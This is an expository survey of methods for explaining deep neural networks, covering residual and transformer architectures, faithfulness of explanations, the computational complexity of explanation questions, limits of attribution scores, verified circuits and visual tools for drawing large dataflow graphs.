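# Explaining deep learning models with many layers: technical limits and visual analytics approaches

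## Deep networks, explanations and visual analytics

A deep learning model is a neural network that passes its input through many successive layers of arithmetic before it produces an output, such as a label for a photograph or the next word of a sentence. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training leaves no record of why a given input leads to a given output. Hospitals or courts that rely on the model, and engineers who have to repair it, may want such a record. Researchers have therefore developed many methods for explaining what a trained network does. Visual analytics combines such automated methods with interactive displays that people use to explore the model and test ideas about it.

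### Layers and the links between them

A network with L layers is a function f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1, where the circle means "applied after". The function f_1 acts on the input, f_2 acts on the result, and so on up to f_L, which produces the output. The number of layers, L, is the network's depth. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, so adding layers would not extend what the network can compute.

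After training, a network's weights stay fixed, but its activations, the numbers each layer produces, change with the input. If h_0 is the input, the activations of layer k are h_k = f_k(h_{k−1}). Many explanation methods use these activations or use gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust each weight, and the same calculation can estimate how much the output would change if one pixel changed.

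Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, run small pattern detectors called filters over every patch of an image. Recurrent networks, once common for text, process a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. Both were fairly shallow at first. The early convolutional network LeNet5 had five layers, and the later VGG had nineteen.

Adding layers to a plain convolutional network can make it less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.54%, against 27.94% for the 18-layer one. It also did worse on the training images, which rules out overfitting. In principle, the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having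 the extra layers pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution. The researchers then added residual connections, which add the input x of a short block of layers to the block's output F(x), giving F(x) + x. With this change, training only has to push F(x) to zero for the block to pass x on unchanged. Residual connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error was almost unchanged at 27.88%. The team also trained networks with 152 layers on ImageNet and more than 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

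Residual connections matter for explanation because they make each layer add its output to the activations it receives. Ignoring the rescaling that real models add, the final activations are a sum: h_L = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_1) + … + F_L(h_{L−1}). Each layer's contribution can therefore be listed separately, but each term still depends on all the terms before it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, linked every layer to all later ones. Their DenseNet concatenates earlier outputs instead of adding them, x_k = H_k([x_0, x_1, …, x_{k−1}]), so layer k receives each predecessor's output separately. This raises the number of connections in a network of L layers from L, in a plain chain, to L(L+1)/2. Layers are densely linked only within blocks, but the largest block of their 264-layer ImageNet model has 64 composite layers and therefore 2,080 connections,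 compared with 64 in a chain.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains an attention step, in which every position draws on other positions through weights computed afresh for each input, and a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. A residual connection adds each part's input to its output. The original model had two stacks of six layers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the design to images by cutting each one into patches and treating the patches as a sequence.

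The links between layers are still getting more complicated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a transformer that carries several parallel residual signals X and mixes them at every layer, X_{k+1} = B_k X_k + C_k F_k(A_k X_k). The mixing matrices A, B and C depend partly on the input, so the strength of a link can differ from one sentence to the next. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), attention residuals give a layer a learned mixture of earlier outputs instead of their fixed sum. Kimi (2026) announced that Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses attention residuals.

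Layer counts depend on what is counted as a layer. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) describes the language model Llama 3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 as having hundreds of layers, but a transformer with L blocks has 2L sub-layers, so the same model may be reported as having 100 layers or 200. A high count also does not guarantee a long chain of reasoning steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) intervened on the inner workings of trained language models and found that layers in the second half do not build further on the intermediate results of earlier ones, and that harder inputs do not lead to deeper processing. This suggests that an explanation of a 100-layer model may not need 100 steps.

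### What an explanation explains

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that estimates population from satellite images. Some of its worst errors were at an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World, which have many buildings and signs of activity but no registered residents. People who want to explain the Disney World estimate might want quite different things from an explanation.

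They might ask which input elements mattered, meaning which pixels, patches or tokens. The usual answer is an attribution map, which scores each input element by how much it contributed to the output and is drawn as a heatmap over the image. Here it might highlight the hotel roofs. They might instead ask what the inner parts represent, for example whether some neuron in a middle layer responds to car parks wherever they occur. Or they might want to know how the computation runs, meaning which activations in early layers raised or lowered which later ones, until the estimate came out too high. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, since many different computations are compatible with the same correct map of the important pixels.

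*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) offers a finer classification, sorting 67 interactive systems into five groups. Two match the questions about input elements and inner parts. The other three are explanation by similar training examples, counterfactuals (the smallest edit to the input that would change the output) and "model behaviour", meaning patterns across a whole set of inputs. The last group comes closest to explaining how the computation runs, though it doesn't require a layer-by-layer account.

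### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, with possibly serious results. In their example, a judge receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since it carries legal weight and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

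Jacovi and Goldberg think that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. An explanation that helps users perform better is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights bear no relation to how the model reached its answer.

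They also reject classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will always depart from the model on some inputs. Users need to know whether it is faithful enough for their model, task and kind of input. This standard is sensible, but there is no settled way to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

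### How visual analytics works

La Rosa and colleagues adopt Keim and colleagues' definition, in which visual analytics "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualizations" to support reasoning and decisions about large, complex data. By contrast, a static heatmap of the Disney World image shows the answer to one question, chosen in advance, about one input. If it highlights the roofs, the reader can accept or reject that result but can't use the heatmap to investigate further.

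An analyst with an interactive system would start from an overview, perhaps a map of all the prediction errors beside a scatter plot in which each dot represents an image and images with similar activations appear close together. She notices a cluster of large overestimates and selects it. Because the views are coordinated, the other displays now show the images in the cluster, their attribution maps and the neurons most active on them. Most of the images contain large car parks, so she suspects that the car parks are causing the overestimates. To test this, she paints over them, runs the network again and sees whether the estimates fall. If they do not, she drops the hypothesis and returns to the overview.

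The visual analytics loop follows an old rule of interface design, "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Keim and colleagues later added a first step, which is to analyse the data and show the important part. This step is hard to avoid with a deep network, since no screen can show every activation of every layer. But an algorithm then selects what the analyst will see, and a poor selection can hide what she is looking for.

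Existing systems seem weakest at testing hypotheses. La Rosa and colleagues found that the field was strong on exploration and called for more systems that let users confirm or refute a hypothesis by changing the input or the model's internals. Some newer tools include this step. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a system for language models in which users identify an internal component, interpret it, and then validate the interpretation.

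Hohman and colleagues offer a convenient way to describe any such tool, by asking six plain questions of it.

| Question | Main answers in the survey |
|---|---|
| Why use a display? | To interpret and explain models, debug and improve them, compare and select them, teach |
| Who uses it? | Model developers, model users with some technical background, non-experts |
| What does it show? | The network's architecture, trained weights, single units and their activations, activations as points in a high-dimensional space, aggregate figures |
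| How does it show it? | Node-link diagrams, scatter plots, line charts, inspection of chosen inputs, interactive experiments, attribution and related algorithms |
| When? | During training or after it |
| Where? | The application domains and models, and the research community around them |

In the population example, a developer (who) debugs a model for population mapping (why and where) after training (when). The developer examines activations (what) in a scatter plot and then edits some inputs (how). The "who" deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a diagram that helps the network's developer may be useless to the official who relies on its estimates.

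### The challenge of advanced architectures

Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, reviewed existing tools and listed six research opportunities, the last of which was visual analytics for advanced architectures. Researchers had built displays such as CNNVis and LSTMVis mostly for basic convolutional and recurrent networks, while residual networks, DenseNets and attention-based models were producing the best results. Choo and Liu wrote that these newer networks were hard to display because they had "several hundreds or thousands" of layers, complicated designs within individual layers, and dense connections between layers. They called for summaries that would make the networks' nodes, layers and connectivity intuitive, and for new interaction techniques to help people interpret and steer the networks.

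The "thousands" of layers was an overstatement. He and colleagues exceeded 1,000 layers only on small images, and the deepest ImageNet models in the two original papers had 152 and 264. The general complaint was fair, though, and it persisted. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected open problems from 58 papers, most of them surveys, and included this one in terms very close to Choo and Liu's. They cite only two of the 58 papers for it, so the repetition doesn't establish a field-wide consensus.

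By 2021, their description of the gap was also no longer quite accurate. La Rosa and colleagues list displays for attention-based models from 2018 onwards. They found that systems for transformers used some of the most complex and novel designs in their survey, because these systems had to show attention flowing across several layers at once. According to *DECODE* (2026), later tools for language models trace information from layer to layer or let users search the model's internals for a concept. These tools work well for users who start with a prompt or concept in mind, but poorly for finding failures that nobody has thought of yet.

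### Depth, architecture and complexity

Only one of Choo and Liu's three difficulties concerns depth as such, and the difference affects what would count as a remedy.

Some limits on explaining deep networks get worse with depth. In a network of L residual blocks, a signal can go through each block or around it, so there are 2^L routes from input to output. Ten blocks give 1,024 routes, and fifty give about a quadrillion, which is too many for any display to show. An explanation method that makes a small error at each layer can also accumulate more error in a deeper network.

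Other problems come from a particular architecture. Dense connections crowd a diagram even when the network is shallow. A ten-layer dense block, for example, has 55 links. With attention, the problem is that the weights look like a ready-made explanation but may not be a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Other limits affect explanations of any complex model, even one with only two layers, and better visualizations of the layers would not help. Saeed and Omlin report that heatmaps mark which pixels were relevant without showing how they worked in combination or how they relate to objects in the scene. When input elements are correlated, it is hard to determine how much each contributed, and methods that shuffle one element but not those correlated with it can produce inputs unlike any real data.

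Telling the three apart requires a comparison that changes one thing at a time. The experiment by He and colleagues is a good model, although it measured accuracy rather than explanation. Going from 18 to 34 layers made the plain networks less accurate and the residual ones more accurate. The depths were matched and the residual versions had no extra parameters, so the loss of accuracy came from adding depth to the plain architecture, not from depth alone. A study that compares a small convolutional network with a large transformer changes depth and architecture together, so it cannot show which of them made the explanation worse.

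## Choosing a question that can be answered

Anyone explaining the Disney World estimate must first decide exactly what to ask. "Why did the model predict this?" can mean several precise questions, and some are far harder for a computer to answer than others. No known method can answer the hardest ones for every network in a reasonable time. Others can be answered quickly, but some of the most popular explanation tools do not answer them.

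### Three versions of "why"

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines three questions about a single prediction. The models it considers take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output, which keeps the mathematics simple. Suppose a toy model labels a satellite image as populated or unpopulated from four such inputs: whether the image shows roofs, roads, car parks and street lights. Its rule is that a populated place has roofs and at least one of the other three. Someone then asks why the model labelled an image with all four as populated.

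One answer is a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would flip the output. Here a single change, removing the roofs, makes the model classify the image as unpopulated.

Another answer is the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output whatever values the other inputs take. Here that set contains two inputs, such as roofs and roads. Roofs alone are not sufficient, even though removing them changes the output, because the model classifies an image with only roofs as unpopulated.

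The third answer is the number of completions (ways of filling in the remaining inputs) that give the output "populated" when the user fixes some of the inputs. With roofs fixed as present, the other three inputs have eight completions, and seven of them give "populated". With only roads fixed, four of the eight do. If all completions are equally likely, these fractions are probabilities.

More formally, for a model M and an input x, the smallest change is the fewest positions that must change in x to give an input y with M(y) ≠ M(x). A sufficient reason is a set S of positions such that M(y) = M(x) for every y that agrees with x on S. The count is the number of inputs y that agree with the fixed values and have M(y) = 1.

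A table of all 16 possible inputs is enough to answer all three questions about the toy model. For a model with 300 inputs, the table would need 2^300 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### How hard the questions are

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would also give one for all the others.

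Barceló and colleagues proved that the smallest-change question is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Checking a proposed change takes one run of the network, but finding one may require trying an enormous number of combinations.

Sufficient reasons are harder to find, because even checking a proposed one means showing that no completion changes the output. Finding the smallest is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if the computer could also solve any NP problem in a single step. Counting completions is complete for #P, the class of problems whose answer is the number of solutions to an NP problem.

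| Question | Decision trees and similar diagrams | Linear model (one layer) | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

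The table supports the common advice that simple models are easier to explain than networks, but it doesn't rank the simple models. Decision trees are a standard example of an interpretable model, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's output is NP-complete. For linear models, that problem is easy but counting is hard, although a fast algorithm can approximate the count. For networks, even a fast approximation of the count is impossible under standard assumptions.

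Questions about networks are hard to answer because networks can imitate any logical circuit. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as a NOT gate, since it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A neuron that adds n inputs, subtracts n − 1 and replaces negative results with zero acts as an AND gate. Hard questions about logical formulas can therefore be turned into questions about networks built from these neurons. These networks need only a small, fixed number of layers, so these complexity classes do not distinguish a network with a few layers from one with a hundred.

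### What depth adds

To find a difference, Barceló and colleagues turned to parameterized complexity, the study of whether a hard problem becomes manageable when one particular number in it is small. Two problems on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, illustrate the idea. One is to find a vertex cover, a set of at most k nodes that touches every link. The other is to find a clique, a set of k nodes that are all linked to one another. Both problems are NP-complete. But an algorithm can find a vertex cover in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph, so for k = 10 the multiplier is about a thousand, however large the graph is. Problems with an algorithm of this kind are called fixed-parameter tractable. For cliques, the obvious method tries every group of k nodes, and a graph of 10,000 nodes has more than 10^33 groups of ten. Most experts believe that finding cliques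 is not fixed-parameter tractable.

Researchers sort problems that are hard in this way into levels called the W hierarchy. Barceló and colleagues used the related W(Maj) hierarchy. Its level t corresponds to logical circuits of depth t made of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A neuron similarly sums its weighted inputs, so layers of neurons translate fairly naturally into layers of these gates.

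They proved that the smallest-change question for networks with 3t + 3 layers is at least as hard as every problem in level t, and belongs to level 3t + 7. The question therefore belongs to level 10 for 6-layer networks (t = 1), and is at least as hard as every problem in level 11 for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If the hierarchy is strict, meaning that each level contains problems that the one below does not, the question is strictly harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones, and in general strictly harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for those with 3t + 3.

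This is evidence that depth can make a question harder, but it covers only the smallest-change question, and only networks whose weights have limited precision (the number of digits may grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of neurons). The theorem also compares only widely separated depths. It compares 18 layers with 72, so it cannot show that the question is harder for the 34-layer network that He and colleagues trained than for their 18-layer one. The question is easier for shallower networks only in a relative sense, since it is already hard for 6 layers.

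Worst-case results like these show that no fast method works for every network, but they don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. The proofs use weights chosen to encode a graph problem, and training may never produce anything similar. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice. The results also describe how computing time grows with network size, so they don't give the time for any one network. They don't measure whether people can understand an explanation either, such as a sufficient reason of 4,000 pixels that a computer might find in a second but nobody could make sense of.

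### Finding the neurons responsible

The questions so far concern only a network's inputs and output. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies questions about what is inside the network. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour, here a set of neurons and the links between them. The basic question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when every other neuron is set to zero.

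Finding the smallest circuit that matches the network on a single input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why some published circuits match the model on a test set and then fail on other data. Most of the other questions they studied are also hard, such as which few neurons to switch off to change the output, or which neurons belong to every sufficient circuit. Even finding a nearly smallest circuit is hard, since they ruled out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

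They also took depth as the parameter and found that the problem of finding circuits remains hard for the first level of the W hierarchy. A small number of layers therefore doesn't make it tractable, even when the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small too. A network that is both shallow and narrow has so few neurons that a computer could try every subset, so the difficulty must come from wide layers. This is compatible with the earlier result that more layers can make the smallest-change question harder.

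Some questions about circuits can be answered quickly. One is how to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which matches the network on an input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes the output. If the neurons are arranged in a list, removing none of them preserves the output and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point in the list, removing one more neuron changes the output. A binary search finds such a point by testing the removal of the first half of the list, then repeatedly halving the stretch in which the output goes from intact to broken. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs of the network. The remaining circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful, but the user knows one that it needs to reproduce the output.

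Neurons that respond to a given concept are also easy to find. For car parks, a program can run the network on one set of images that contain them and another set that does not, then list the neurons whose activations exceed some threshold on every image in the first set and on none in the second. It is also manageable to check whether a behaviour survives whichever few neurons are removed from a chosen group, provided the group is small.

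Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding programs, which remove components one at a time when doing so barely changes the output, may in effect be solving the quasi-minimal problem. This would explain why the programs often return a sensible circuit that is not the smallest or that fails on new inputs. They accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes the general problem easier, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

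The hardness results mainly assume that P ≠ NP, that the first level of the W hierarchy contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable and, for the comparison of depths, that the W(Maj) hierarchy is strict. P versus NP is still open. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about the time needed to solve certain logic problems, with a proof that OpenAI checked in Lean, a language for verifying proofs. The refutation does not disprove any of the three assumptions. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the hypothesis implied the assumption about the W hierarchy, so refuting it only removes an argument for that assumption.

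### Questions that attribution scores cannot settle

Attribution maps avoid this obstacle, because many methods can score every pixel of an image in seconds. But users often rely on the scores for questions they do not answer. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would make the model's decision more favorable, and a radiologist may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's diagnosis. Both are questions about what the model would do if one part of the input changed.

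*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output for a baseline, such as an all-black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input element, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_p(x_p), the score of element j depends only on f_j. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

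A model with a single input shows what goes wrong. Write relu(x) for max(0, x), and compare two small networks:

- A(x) = relu(x)
- B(x) = 4 relu(x) − 6 relu(x − 0.5)

Both give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness requires any such method to give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But if the input rises to 1.1, A rises to 1.1 and B falls to 0.8. The user therefore cannot tell from the positive score whether raising the input would raise the output. A score of zero has the same limitation. The network 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − 0.5) gives 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its input gets a score of zero, yet its output is falling steeply at x = 1. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because any of the separate functions can behave like this.

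Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a statistical test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises or that it falls. Under each hypothesis, the test's guaranteed rate of correct answers is its lowest rate across all models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the model and answers "falls" with probability p is right with probability p if the output falls and 1 − p if it rises, so the two rates add up to 1. For complete and linear methods, the researchers proved that no test based only on the scores can guarantee a higher total. This result concerns the worst case, but they also found frequent errors on average for simple polynomial models, and in experiments on eight datasets.

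These misreadings happen in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem shows that this does not follow.

A simple remedy is to run the model again with the input changed. Two runs, at 1 and at 1.1, are enough to tell A from B. A question about a wider range of values takes more runs, and users have to decide which changes they care about, which is probably a benefit. The gradient, which many practitioners consider cruder than SHAP, also gives the correct answer for very small changes, since it is 1 for A and −2 for B at x = 1. The analyst who paints over the car parks and reruns the population network is testing a change directly in this way, and an interactive display can make it easy to try many such changes. A poor edit can make the result misleading, though,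 because a painted-over image may look like nothing in the training data.

This limit doesn't depend on depth. The networks in the example have one hidden layer with at most two neurons. The general theorem requires only that the family of models can represent enough functions made of straight segments, and ordinary networks of modest size can. Choosing a shallower network therefore doesn't avoid the limit, unless the network is so simple that it is nearly linear.

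### Explanations with guarantees

Some researchers have responded to the hardness results by choosing easier questions, about which they can prove more. Instead of the smallest sufficient reason, they look for a minimal one, which stops being sufficient if any single input element is removed. They also let the other elements vary only within a small distance ε of their actual values. Both changes make the problem easier, but the second weakens the explanation, because a set of pixels that determines the output under faint noise may not determine it under a larger change, such as someone painting over a car park.

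The standard procedure starts with the whole input and tries to remove one element at a time. After each removal, a verifier program tries to prove that no allowed change to the removed elements changes the predicted class. Each proof is an NP-complete problem, and the procedure needs one for every element. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 elements, so at ten seconds per proof the procedure would take almost six days.

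*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up by first shrinking the network. The method merges neurons in the same layer that behave alike over the allowed range, and the reduced network outputs an interval that is guaranteed to contain the original network's output. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the chosen elements are sufficient for the original network too. If the intervals overlap, the test is inconclusive, and the program tries again with a slightly larger network. The explanation gets smaller as the network grows, until it is minimal for the original network.

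Their toy example uses the input (0, 1, 1), for which a small network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. They fix the second and third elements and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron then ranges from 3 to 5, class 1 from 15 to 22, and class 2 from 46 to 55. Class 2 always scores higher, since its lowest score (46) is above class 1's highest (22), so the two fixed elements are a sufficient explanation. The intervals are exact because all the weights are positive. With weights of both signs, simple interval arithmetic ignores how neurons vary together, and its bounds tend to loosen with each layer.

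In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied verification to circuits. They joined the full network and a candidate circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. A verifier then checked whether any input close to a few chosen images could make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. They compared this method with the usual one, which tests a circuit only on the chosen images. In the table, a circuit is robust if it stays within the tolerance for every input close to those images, and the times are averages per circuit.

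| Task | Components in the network | Robust circuits, usual method | Time, usual method | Robust circuits, verified method | Time, verified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 100% | 3 min |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 100% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 100% | 17 min |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 100% | 50 min |

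The usual method's circuits were only slightly simpler than the verified ones, for example 16 filters against 19 for the small photographs, and most of them failed on images slightly different from those used to test them. Whether a circuit remains valid also depends on the values given to the neurons outside it. When Hadad and colleagues let those values vary, between 33% and 63% of the circuits from standard methods remained valid.

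They also show that a circuit can be "minimal", in the sense that no single component can be removed, and still be larger than necessary. Suppose a network combines three components by exclusive or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first component gives the answer, and the other two are identical and cancel out. Removing any one of the three can change the output, so a program that tries removing one at a time keeps all three, although the first alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they gave conditions under which their verified circuits have that property.

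The networks are tiny by current standards. The largest, used for the small photographs, has two residual blocks, with five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers in total. The taxiing and traffic-sign networks, which Bassan and colleagues also used, have five and four layers respectively. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, but they expect the method to apply more widely as verifiers improve. For now, someone with a hundred-layer model can get a circuit without a guarantee or ask a narrower question, such as whether the population estimate falls when the car parks disappear.

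## Drawing an architecture with hundreds of layers

Engineers often start studying an unfamiliar network by drawing a dot for each neuron and a line for each weight. This works for the small networks in textbooks, but with a hundred layers the lines cover the whole screen. Every practical tool therefore has to omit most of the network, and the tools differ mainly in how they select what to omit.

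### The arithmetic of clutter

A convolutional network with 100 layers and 256 channels per layer has 25,600 channels, each the output of one filter across the whole image. Each channel normally takes input from all 256 channels of the previous layer, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 links between two adjacent layers and 99 × 65,536, or about 6.5 million, in total. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2.1 million pixels, so there are about three links for every pixel.

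The lines also cross. If every dot in a row of n connects to every dot in a second row of n, each pair of dots in one row forms exactly one crossing with each pair in the other. The total is [n(n − 1)/2]², which for n = 256 is about 1.07 billion crossings between two layers. Reordering the dots does not change this number, so a layout program cannot reduce it that way.

Drawing each layer as a single box makes a plain chain of 100 layers easy to draw, since it has only 100 links. A densely connected block of 100 layers is still hard to draw this way because it has 100 × 101/2 = 5,050 links. Residual connections are much easier, since a bypass around every two layers adds only 50 lines to the chain.

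Software libraries store a network at a level of detail between neurons and layers, as a dataflow graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each link carries an array of numbers, called a tensor, from one operation to the next. A convolution with 256 channels is a single node in this graph. *Towards Efficient Visual Simplification of Computational Graphs in Deep Neural Networks* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the graph of ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, has 1,120 operations and 1,629 connections, and that of the language model BERT has 5,698 and 7,340. These numbers are far below 6.5 million, but the graphs are still too large for one readable picture.

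### Folding up the dataflow graph

*Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that draws the dataflow graphs of models built in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Standard layout programs produced a tangle even for a one-layer model that computes WX + B, because the graph also contains operations that create, assign, read and log the weights. The tool therefore simplifies the graph before drawing it.

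It first removes constants and logging operations from the layout. Each connects to only one other operation, so removing them doesn't break any path between the remaining nodes.

Next, it groups operations by name. Programmers can give operations names that work like folder paths. *TensorBoard*, the tool's documentation, gives an example in which the operations hidden/alpha, hidden/weights and hidden/biases become one box called "hidden". The program bundles all the links between two boxes into a single line. Bundling reduces crossings and lets the program lay out the inside of each box separately, so the rest of the picture stays fairly stable when a user opens a box.

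Some nodes still connect to almost everything, such as those that calculate gradients, report errors or save the model's state. The tool moves these to an area on the right and replaces their lines with small icons beside the nodes they connect to. Most of them do bookkeeping, so the main diagram usually loses little. Users can move a node back.

The tool then looks for repetition. If several boxes have the same internal structure and their names differ only by a number at the end, it collapses them into one stack. It also gives boxes with the same structure the same colour. In a network with 100 identical layers of 12 operations each, grouping by name reduces 1,200 nodes to 100, and stacking reduces those to one. Thorhallsson points out in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, a set of slides on the tool, that finding repeated structures in a graph is NP-hard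 in general. The numbered names narrow the search.

Users see only the top level at first and double-click a box to open it. This follows the "overview first" rule of visual analytics.

The method depends heavily on giving operations good names. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues found that many users renamed their operations repeatedly until the picture matched their idea of the model, especially before sharing it. This makes the diagrams clear, but the boxes show how the programmer thinks about the network and may not correspond to any division of labour that the network learned in training.

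Grouping can also make the diagram show loops that the network does not have. Suppose operation C feeds A, A feeds B, and B feeds D. If grouping by name puts A and B in one box and C and D in another, the two boxes appear to feed each other. Pan and colleagues remove such loops by splitting one of the boxes, here into C and D. They do this only at the top level, because repeated splitting could make the number of boxes grow exponentially.

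Their tool also stacks repeated blocks more aggressively than TensorBoard, the program that contains the TensorFlow visualizer. With two levels of BERT open, TensorBoard drew more than 4,000 elements and their tool drew fewer than 100. The researchers then gave 24 engineers and graduate students four tasks and one of the two tools each. Those with the new tool were more accurate at counting the layers of a 34-layer residual network and at checking a diagram against its code (p = 0.028 for both). The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy at recognising a network's family or putting two operations in order. The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, because only 12 people used each tool and the researchers used a test for paired measurements even though nobody used both tools.

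Size is less of an obstacle than it was. *Model Explorer* (Li and Jin, 2024) presents a Google tool that calculates a layer's layout only when the user opens it, and draws with the graphics processor. It displayed 50,000 nodes at 60 frames per second on a 2019 laptop. The test graph was random and had only 5,000 links, whereas real dataflow graphs usually have more links than nodes, so the test demonstrates drawing speed but not readability. The tool can also colour nodes by measured values, which is more useful for diagnosis. In one case, engineers had compressed a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and the colours showed that the loss of quality was near the bottom of the graph.

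A much simpler diagram is enough for a figure in a research paper. *Net2Vis* (2019) describes a program that generates such figures from a convolutional network's code, using drawing conventions based on a review of papers from two major computer vision conferences. In a user study, the program made diagrams easier to produce and read.

### Clustering neurons and their links

A dataflow graph looks the same whatever the weights are. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, which was developed with a team of six deep learning experts. CNNVis works at the level of neurons and groups them by their activity.

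The program divides the layers into groups, ending a group at each pooling layer (a layer that shrinks the image by summarising small regions). It shows one representative layer per group, and users can expand the group to see the others.

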